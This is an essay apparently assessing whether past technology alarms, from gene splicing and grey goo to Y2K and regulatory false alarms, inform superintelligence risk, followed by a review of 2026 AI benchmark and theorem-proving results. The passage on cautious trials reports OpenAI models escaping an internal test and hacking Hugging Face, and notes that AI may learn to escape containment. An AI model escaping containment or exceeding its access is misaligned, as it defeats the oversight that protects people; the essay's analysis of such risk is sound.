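Biologists in the 1970s could not predict the danger of their experiments from theory or point to billions of years of similar events in nature. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer virus from person to person. Berg postponed the experiment.

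By 1973 other researchers had made gene splicing much easier, and many laboratories wanted to use it. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would give bacteria DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors. The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have respected it.

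About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while risky ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of *E. coli* that depended on chemicals rarely found outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into detailed rules in 1976 and banned the most worrying experiments.

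Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then tested the fear directly. Working under the strictest containment, they put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Their results, published in 1979, showed that the altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By then the institutes had begun to relax the rules, and they relaxed them much further in the early 1980s. From 1982, diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

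James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. He had a point about the delay, since some researchers waited years for permission they turned out not to need. But nobody knew that in 1974, and the way to find out was to do the experiments carefully. The scientists also kept the rules open to revision, so overestimating the danger did less harm as evidence came in.

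The evidence showed that most uses of gene splicing were safe, but not all. A long run of harmless experiments is weak evidence about the safety of a new kind of experiment. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people would one day build molecule-sized machines that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines could live on ordinary matter in the wild, they might multiply out of control and consume the living world.

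He calculated that if a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, there are 36 doublings in ten hours, which turn one machine into more than 68 billion. At that rate, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the idea to a much wider audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for Wired magazine in 2000.

But doubling requires energy and materials. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that a swarm that spread quickly would give off enough waste heat to be easy to detect. One slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the living world, which might give people time to fight it. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that the machines could not exist, because a mechanical arm made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to place single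 atoms. Drexler rejected this, and they never agreed.

Drexler revised his warning in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. They argued that a fixed benchtop machine that depended on special chemicals and outside instructions could do the same work more efficiently, without being able to survive in the wild. A runaway replicator, they wrote, would be difficult to design and have no commercial use, so people would be very unlikely to make one by accident. They still worried that someone might use the technology to make weapons.

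Their answer was to avoid the danger by design, which is persuasive because the safe machine is also the more profitable one. But nobody has yet built a general-purpose molecular assembler, safe or dangerous, so the answer is untested and grey goo should not be listed among the fears that proved false.

### The year 2000 computer bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. Their programs would read 00 as 1900, so a loan made in 1999 could appear to be minus 99 years old in 2000. As 2000 approached, people feared that banks, power grids, air traffic control and nuclear weapons might fail on the same night.

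The fault was real. In the mid-1990s the cash registers at a Michigan grocery store kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Programmers around the world searched old code for dates and either added the missing digits or changed the program to treat low numbers as years from 2000 onward. The consulting firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion.

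Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites failed for a few days. In a serious error, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

Programmers who had made the Y2K repairs said the quiet night proved the work had been worthwhile. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted, and his best evidence came from places that had done little. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent much less than the United States or Britain, and some Western governments had brought embassy staff home from Russia as a precaution, but all three countries had few problems. So did many American schools and an estimated 1.5 million small American businesses that had made no repairs.

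Defenders of the repairs have a partial answer. Russia relied less on computers. Countries that started late could use tools and corrected software that others had already paid for, and a bank in Milan benefited when an American supplier fixed its products. But these points don't explain the small businesses that did nothing in a country that relied heavily on computers.

Repairs to large, connected systems such as banks' central computers probably prevented real harm, because tests had shown that the programs would fail. For an ordinary office computer, it would often have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. Nobody can reliably estimate how much money was wasted, because no major bank skipped the repairs and so there is no comparison.

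### Which methods could work for superintelligence

Physicists could settle the fear of a burning atmosphere by calculation because they had equations for what would feed the fire and what would put it out. Good's idea of self-improving AI has a similar form, because progress runs away if each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. But nobody has equations for either effect comparable to those for hot nitrogen, and no theory predicts what aims a network will have after training.

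Natural evidence about superintelligence is also scarce. Collisions like those in the LHC have occurred many times in nature, but as far as anyone knows, a superintelligence has never arisen. The nearest case is the rise of humans, which went badly for many other large animals. This is one case, and humans evolved without anyone trying to shape their aims, so it supports worry more than any particular estimate of the risk.

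Programmers can only repair a fault they have identified. In 1999 they knew what the Y2K bug was, could find it in the code, and had a fixed deadline. A misbehaving AI model has no faulty lines of code to find. Drexler's solution, leaving out the dangerous feature, is possible in principle for AI, since companies could build narrow tools instead of general agents that act on their own. But a free-living nanomachine had no commercial value, whereas many customers want an AI system that can do a whole job unsupervised.

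The remaining method, cautious trial, is the most promising. Developers can begin with weaker systems, contain them, try to provoke the feared behavior, and relax or tighten the rules as they learn, as the biologists did after Asilomar. But AI systems may be able to work out how to escape, which Curtiss's bacteria could not do. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of an internal test. Trials of weaker systems, like the early gene-splicing experiments, may also provide little evidence about something of a new kind. A cautious trial of a full superintelligence would be safe only if the containment held against a system cleverer than the people who designed the containment.

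Without a decisive method, people have to rely on expert judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal, and compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The paper argues that managers often have to act on rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that AI does not raise the usual puzzle about tiny chances of enormous disasters, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

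The formula of Ord and colleagues applies differently to AI than to the LHC. The concern with the LHC was that an argument for safety might be wrong, but the most extreme estimates for AI come from arguments for doom, which can be wrong too. Suppose someone accepts Yudkowsky's 95 percent if his argument is sound, but thinks it has a 40 percent chance of being flawed and would put the risk at 5 percent in that case. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 59 percent. Allowing for mistakes also pushes up very low estimates, such as LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent. To keep the total below that, he would need to be almost certain that his reasons for confidence are sound, or have separate grounds for thinking AI safe even if they are not.

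## How often past alarms were wrong

Historians have documented those six alarms unusually well, so they are a poor guide to how often alarms are wrong. Estimating that requires a base rate, which is the share of cases in a reference class (the past cases chosen for comparison with the new one) that turned out a given way. Mueller and other sceptics assume that alarms very rarely come true, but few people have tried to count.

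### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against a suspected danger before the proof is complete. Critics commonly complained that it made governments regulate dangers that did not exist. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested that complaint. Earlier, the editors of a 2001 European Environment Agency volume on ignored warnings had invited industry representatives to send in cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

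Hansen and his colleagues searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of which came from four works.

They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies where these existed, then national reviews, then journal articles.

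Only four cases qualified as false alarms. In 2013, Hansen and Tickner updated the work in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and gave a verdict on every case.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
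| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most harmful of the four false alarms was over swine flu. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain resembling the flu that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. Officials suspended the program after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

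The other three did less damage. From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not affect humans the same way. American regulators were slow to approve food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation and leaves the food safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had extra corn planted because it expected a disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the harvest again. The blight returned but did much less harm, probably because of the weather.

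Two of these four alarms, swine flu and corn blight, were not about technology. A false alarm can still be reasonable. Hansen and Tickner think Ford's decision was defensible given what scientists knew. One member of the vaccine advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have avoided most of the harm, though others doubted that officials could have distributed the vaccine in time.

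### What the count leaves out

Four out of 88 is not the base rate of false alarms, because the researchers started with alarms that somebody had already called false. Their sample should therefore contain more false alarms than a fair sample would. Even so, they judged 28 of the 88 to be real, including the damage to the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

Their definition also kept the number of false alarms low. It excluded the MMR vaccine because no government stopped parents from having their children vaccinated, even though the fear that the vaccine caused autism was false and reduced vaccination rates in Britain. The definition suits a study of whether governments overreact, but someone studying whether the public panics too easily would also count MMR and the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would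 make the number too high, since one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

The two sides counted different things. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which supplied many of the 88 cases, included scares in which people had exaggerated "a very small risk". Hansen and Tickner's definition requires good evidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Some arguments about AI also confuse exaggerated risks with nonexistent ones. If the true risk of extinction were 1 percent, a 10 percent estimate would be a large exaggeration, but the danger would still be real.

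In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the attempt to count but argued that the researchers had labeled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, their evidence that a risk was real included a company's contamination of its own product and regulators' assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil. They also treated statistical associations as proof of cause and effect. Cox wrote that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by such standards.

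His criticism is a good reason to doubt the figure of 28. But accepting it would mostly move cases from "real" to "undecided", and would not by itself show that any alarm was false. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner granted that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they remained confident that genuine false alarms were rare.

The 32 undecided cases leave enough room for disagreement that a sceptic and a worrier could both find support in the figures. If all 32 proved false, and all 11 unregulated alarms were false too, 47 of the 88 alarms would be false. If all 32 proved real, there would be at least 60 real risks.

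Some of the undecided cases have become clearer since. Hansen and Tickner left mobile phones undecided mainly because there was too little evidence about people who had used them for more than ten years. Skeptic magazine reports that reputable studies find no causal link between mobile phones and cancer, although Joel Moskowitz, a public health researcher at Berkeley, disagrees. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization and published in 2024 also found no link with brain cancer, even after ten or more years of use, so that alarm was probably false. But Teflon was also undecided, and in 2023 the organization's cancer agency classified PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as carcinogenic to humans.

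### A count that began with controversies

According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, the sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed. This meant he did not start with a set of alleged false alarms. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists asbestos, thalidomide, DDT and the artificial sweeteners cyclamates among the subjects. Mazur chose old cases because scientists had had time to learn more about them. He judged that 18 of the warnings, or 58 percent, were valid and 13 were not.

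This sample is much better, but it is small and covers only alarms that became controversial. Mazur's verdicts are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner cite him for the view that the alarm over the flavoring MSG was false, but they classify MSG as a real risk.

Mazur also looked for signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. They were also more often true when few other health scares were in the news. Heavily promoted warnings were no more or less likely to be true.

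Mazur's signs are mixed for the warning about superintelligence. Many distinguished scientists support it, but extinction is a forecast and not a research finding, campaigners have spread the warning, and the news is full of other worries about AI. These signs can mislead. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in her 1962 book *Silent Spring* was one of the most important of the century, though she wrote as a journalist and soon after a false alarm over weedkiller on cranberries.

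### Why failed alarms are easy to find

People remember ridiculous fears because they make good stories, and often exaggerate them in the retelling. For example, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said at a conference in 2024 that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Some Victorian doctors did worry that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, but that is a much smaller fear than the end of humanity.

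Defenders of old warnings often reply that many of the ones people mocked were partly right. Electricity is one example. In 1889 a wire that was supposed to carry only a low voltage killed John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, above a New York street, and angry residents demanded that companies bury their wires. Other critics correctly predicted that a technology would change manners or morals, and later generations didn't mind. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the old fears were baseless. It gives much less support to a warning of extinction, because if only part of that warning came true, the harm would matter less than everyone dying.

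Alarms also look false when people act on them in time. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. A ban might have caused more botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 American regulators instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the harmful chemicals. Critics later listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares, but the new rules, like the Y2K repairs, had left little harm to see.

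This explanation is too convenient if people use it for every alarm. Anyone who defends an alarm this way needs separate evidence that the harm would otherwise have happened, such as test results or damage in places where no one took precautions.

Some lists also count a prediction as failed before enough time has passed to test it. Landau-Taylor's list in Palladium includes fears that global warming would make the planet too hot for human life. Those fears were probably exaggerated, but the planet is still warming, and Hansen and Tickner class warming as a real risk.

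### Survivors and the anthropic shadow

As in the collider debate, only survivors can compile a record of disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate the frequency of disasters that could kill everyone. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that left no one alive to observe them.

Suppose a planet has a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption in some period, and life has a chance Q of surviving one. Among the worlds where observers are still alive afterward, the share that had an eruption is:

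PQ / (PQ + 1 − P)

If the chance of an eruption (P) is 50 percent and the chance of surviving one (Q) is 10 percent, only about 9 percent of the surviving worlds had an eruption. A survivor who took that 9 percent for the true rate would greatly underestimate how often eruptions happen. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay from the blog Cold Button Issues, applies this reasoning to failed prophecies of doom.

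In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion, pointing out that survival is evidence of low risk. Suppose people think it equally likely that a disaster that would kill everyone has a 50 percent or a 1 percent chance of happening each century, and they then survive ten centuries. Their chance of surviving that long was about 0.1 percent if the higher figure is right and about 90 percent if the lower one is. They should be almost certain that the lower figure is right, even though they could not have observed anything but their own survival.

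His argument also works for disasters that kill everyone only some of the time. Imagine that a planet has had k eruptions in n generations and life survived them all. The probability of a particular history of this kind is:

Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The last part, the chance of surviving k eruptions, does not contain P, so it doesn't affect which value of P fits the history best. That value is k/n, the observed rate. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but they are also more common on planets where eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

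People who believe in the shadow often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. A catch of only large fish is no evidence about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas answers that the number of small fish doesn't affect the size of the holes, whereas the level of danger does affect whether anyone survives to study it.

The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence, since they could never have observed the alternative. Thomas imagines a Martian, never in danger herself, who studies Earth's history and concludes from the lack of fatal eruptions that they are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same facts has no obvious reason to conclude anything different. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 essay, reached the same view with a similar argument. I find no good answer to this argument in the case for an anthropic shadow.

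This partly restores support for the sceptics' appeal to history. If earlier dangers had been as great as the prophets claimed, people probably would not have survived, so their survival is evidence against those claims. The longer people were exposed to a danger, the stronger that evidence is. The world has gone 81 years since Nagasaki without another nuclear attack. If the risk had been 5 percent a year, the chance of this would have been under 2 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been 44 percent, so the record is strong evidence against the higher figure but not the lower one. There is no such record for superintelligence, because nobody has yet lived alongside one.

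### Turning a base rate into a probability

A base rate is only a starting point, since a new alarm may have features that are more common among true alarms than false ones. Suppose 10 of 100 comparable alarms were true, and people who build the technology raised half of the true alarms (5) and a tenth of the false ones (9). If the new alarm also comes from builders, the relevant rate is 5 out of 14, or about 36 percent, instead of 10 percent.

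This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It is quicker with odds, which start at 10 to 90. Multiplying by five gives 50 to 90, which is again about 36 percent.

The result depends heavily on the reference class:

| Reference class | Share that were true | With a feature five times as common in true alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Comic newspaper panics (invented figure: 1 in 100) | 1% | 5% |
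| Predictions that civilization would end (invented figure: 0 in 20) | About 5% | 19% |
| The example above (invented figure: 10 in 100) | 10% | 36% |
| Mazur's health controversies (18 in 31) | 58% | 87% |

The second row uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Without this rule, 20 failed predictions would imply that the next one had no chance of coming true.

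The probability ranges from 5 to 87 percent, although nothing about AI differs between the rows, partly because "true" means different things in different rows. In Mazur's class, it means that a technology posed a real threat to health. The 87 percent would therefore be the estimated probability that AI poses some serious danger, a claim Lambert and Narayanan would accept, and not that it will kill everyone.

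The second row is the closest match for extinction. But it contains no true alarms, so nobody can know which features true ones have, and the factor of five is a guess. It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. Someone who compares AI only with technologies that frightened their builders has already counted the builders' fear and can't multiply by five for it again. Experts' warnings usually include a technical argument, so multiplying once for the expertise and again for the argument is also double counting.

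### The record of warnings about AI

Warnings about AI itself are a narrower reference class. The most famous alleged false alarm was about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

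OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but it did not say that the model threatened humanity, and it delayed the full release by only nine months. Its fears about easily produced fake text also proved reasonable for later models. Because this false alarm was about a modest harm, it is weak evidence against warnings of extinction.

Warnings that AI would cause a catastrophe by a date that has now passed are hard to find. Yudkowsky's old forecast of superhuman AI by 2021 was wrong, but most people who worry about AI avoid such early dates. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to surpass humans in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043. Campaigners have also proposed strict rules for models that were much weaker than today's and have caused no catastrophe. People who ask for precautions too early lose credibility, even though proposing a precaution is not the same as predicting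 a disaster.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (November 2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman writes that he used to side with the sceptics. When he checked both groups' predictions, he concluded that the sceptics had been wrong about nearly everything and that the "crazy people" giving the warnings had been right for a decade.

Bregman's main example of a sceptic is the writer Ed Zitron, who declared in 2024 that generative AI had peaked. In 2025 Zitron wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired. Gemini passed 750 million users a year later. Bregman relies on *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, in which the engineer Dan Luu reviewed 26 of Zitron's predictions and, by Bregman's account, found all but one wrong.

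Bregman puts Daniel Kokotajlo on the other side. Kokotajlo did not work in the industry when he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. He correctly predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks unaided, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. He later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, and Bregman writes that the world is running about five months ahead of that scenario.

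This is good evidence that people who expected rapid progress understood AI better than those who thought it was a fad, and a reason to take Kokotajlo's next forecast of AI's abilities seriously. But Bregman's successes are predictions about what AI would be able to do. The deadly part of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons, is set in 2030, so nobody can check it yet.

Bregman also compares one of the least successful sceptics with one of the most successful forecasters. Zitron predicted that AI would fail as a technology and a business. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to keep improving, so Zitron's mistakes aren't evidence against their view. People who worry about AI have also made bad predictions, such as Hinton's about radiologists.

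The choice of period also affects whether optimists or sceptics look more accurate. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) studied earlier AI forecasts partly because of a common view that people had repeatedly overhyped the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Anyone who compared the two groups in 1985 would have judged the sceptics more accurate. Bregman's comparison covers the past decade, when the optimists did much better.

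### What a better dataset would contain

Luu's earlier work, *futurist predictions*, suggests a fairer method. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he could not choose them for being right or wrong. He found that their predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

A dataset of technological alarms should begin the same way, with a list that researchers choose without knowing how the cases ended. They could include every new technology that a few leading newspapers and scientific journals discussed in certain years. The list would then contain dull cases as well as funny ones, along with technologies that nobody warned about and that later did great harm. Alexander's comparison of false alarms with missed harms requires cases of that last kind.

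To measure how often past alarms were wrong, one team would record what people predicted about each technology, including how many deaths they expected, by when and with what probability. It would also note whether the warning came from builders, independent scientists, campaigners or rivals, whether they stood to gain, and whether they explained how the harm would happen. A second team, which had not seen those notes, would judge what happened, separating harms that never came, harms that people prevented, and cases that are still undecided. It should count a harm as prevented only if tests, or results from places that took no precautions, suggest the harm would otherwise have happened.

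Such a dataset could show whether most alarms about technology are false and whether builders' warnings are more reliable than other people's. It would be less informative about catastrophes, because few builders have warned of one. If it contained 20 such warnings and 2 had come true, the true rate for such warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. It would contain no true alarms about extinction, so people would still have to judge that risk mainly from evidence about AI.

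## What present AI abilities say about superintelligence

Early in 2025, the best AI models got more than nine in ten questions wrong on a hard academic exam. By November 2026, a newer model had helped to prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics. Many people infer from this progress that superintelligence is now likely enough and close enough to justify concern.

The case for concern depends on three separate claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, and that it would be dangerous. Present AI abilities support the first claim most, because each new ability removes a reason for thinking that machines can't do that kind of work. In a 2022 essay quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Current models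 also get a great deal of practice at solving problems, so their results don't strictly refute that statement, but the results do make a general barrier to human-level machine intelligence much less plausible.

An AI system's abilities are weak evidence that it is dangerous. They limit how much harm it could do, but whether it would do that harm depends on its goals and on whether people could stop it. Proving a theorem provides no evidence about either. The results from 2026 therefore matter mainly for the claim that superintelligence is near.

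### Exams, physics problems and unfamiliar games

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions from many fields. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced the exam and reported a best AI score of 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable could use tools during the exam, which may explain part of the rise.

The answers to an exam are already known to someone and may be online. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reduced that problem by collecting 50 unpublished questions from theoretical physicists. A world expert working without AI could typically answer one in about a day or less. One question was to find the four-dimensional version of a published five-dimensional calculation about a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. To answer it, an AI agent had to work out what the terse wording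 meant, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them. This took one of the original authors about a day. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Every answer was one or more numbers that would be very hard to guess. Each agent took the test once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Correct out of 50, with web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
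| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web search failed only one question, which no agent solved. It gave a curve and asked which equation produced it. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the physicists then found subtle errors in their own solutions. The run cost about $2.33 per question.

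These were "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. Taking away web search made little difference, which suggests that the models had memorized much of the physics literature. A sceptic could reasonably ask how the models would do in a situation that no literature covers.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 percent, according to R&D World, although people could solve every game. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent when it had to rely on its own notes, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that software, it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96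 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in learning from few actions. It still doesn't call Astra a general intelligence because, unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### New theorems

A model can't solve an open problem in mathematics by repeating an answer from its training data, because no answer is known. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

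The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mathematicians and programmers certified it the next day, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people ran the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

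Few people expected this so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes this one, by the end of the year.

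Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to the proof, so it doesn't show what Claude can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts this expert guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Another AI system, which the startup Physical Superintelligence ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The conjecture limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones on most inputs.

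These theorems are better evidence than any exam score, because they are research results that experts had tried and failed to prove. But they all come from mathematics, the subject in which a computer can most easily check answers.

### Planning experiments on AI

Good's idea of runaway improvement depends on how well AI can do AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that work, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. Its eight tasks included choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every case, ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip.

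Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task and no AI help in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as their standard, and compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

The multiplier is 2 if the model took 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, though with so few tasks the true figure could plausibly be between 1.15 and 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123.

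The tasks came with a quick, clear score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring method from two older models on four of the tasks, and the multipliers fell by about half. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. No human attempted the tasks without the scoring method, so people might have slowed down as well.

They also used a model to sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. It found no component new to the research literature in any of them, or in any of the human submissions. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little for anyone to invent much, in which case the result doesn't show whether models or people are more inventive.

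Putting these results into an existing forecasting model moves its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at their small tasks improves at the same rate as skill at the AI companies' far larger experiments.

### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for ability that is excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on others that look similar. Skill at one task predicts skill at another less reliably in AI than in people, who can almost always do subtraction if they can do calculus. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic questions, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, the models they tested did much worse.

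She traces this to how models learn. People explore the world with their bodies and care what happens to them, whereas a model begins by predicting text, so it can reach right answers for the wrong reasons. An earlier image-recognition system learned to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often measured malignant lesions.

Mitchell concludes that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in real use. A model may have seen the questions during training, and a score doesn't measure whether it could answer reworded versions. She adds that a job is more than a collection of tasks, since a worker has to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change.

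Some of her evidence is already old. The ruler example dates from 2018, and she wrote in June 2026, before the Riemann proof and Astra's success at unfamiliar games. A model can't have proved a new theorem by having seen the answer. Her point about jobs has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability.

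### Choosing what to research

Models are also weak at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten human researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. It estimates that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77 percent of the time.

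The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent on the test, where guessing would give 50. The other models' scores were close enough to 50 percent to be luck. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, and they did no better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), she reports that two other models scored near chance.

Fable 5 was right on 60 percent of the pairs overall, but it did much worse on one kind of pair. According to Baig and colleagues, it was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although they had been told not to focus on that. A better prompt might correct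 much of this bias.

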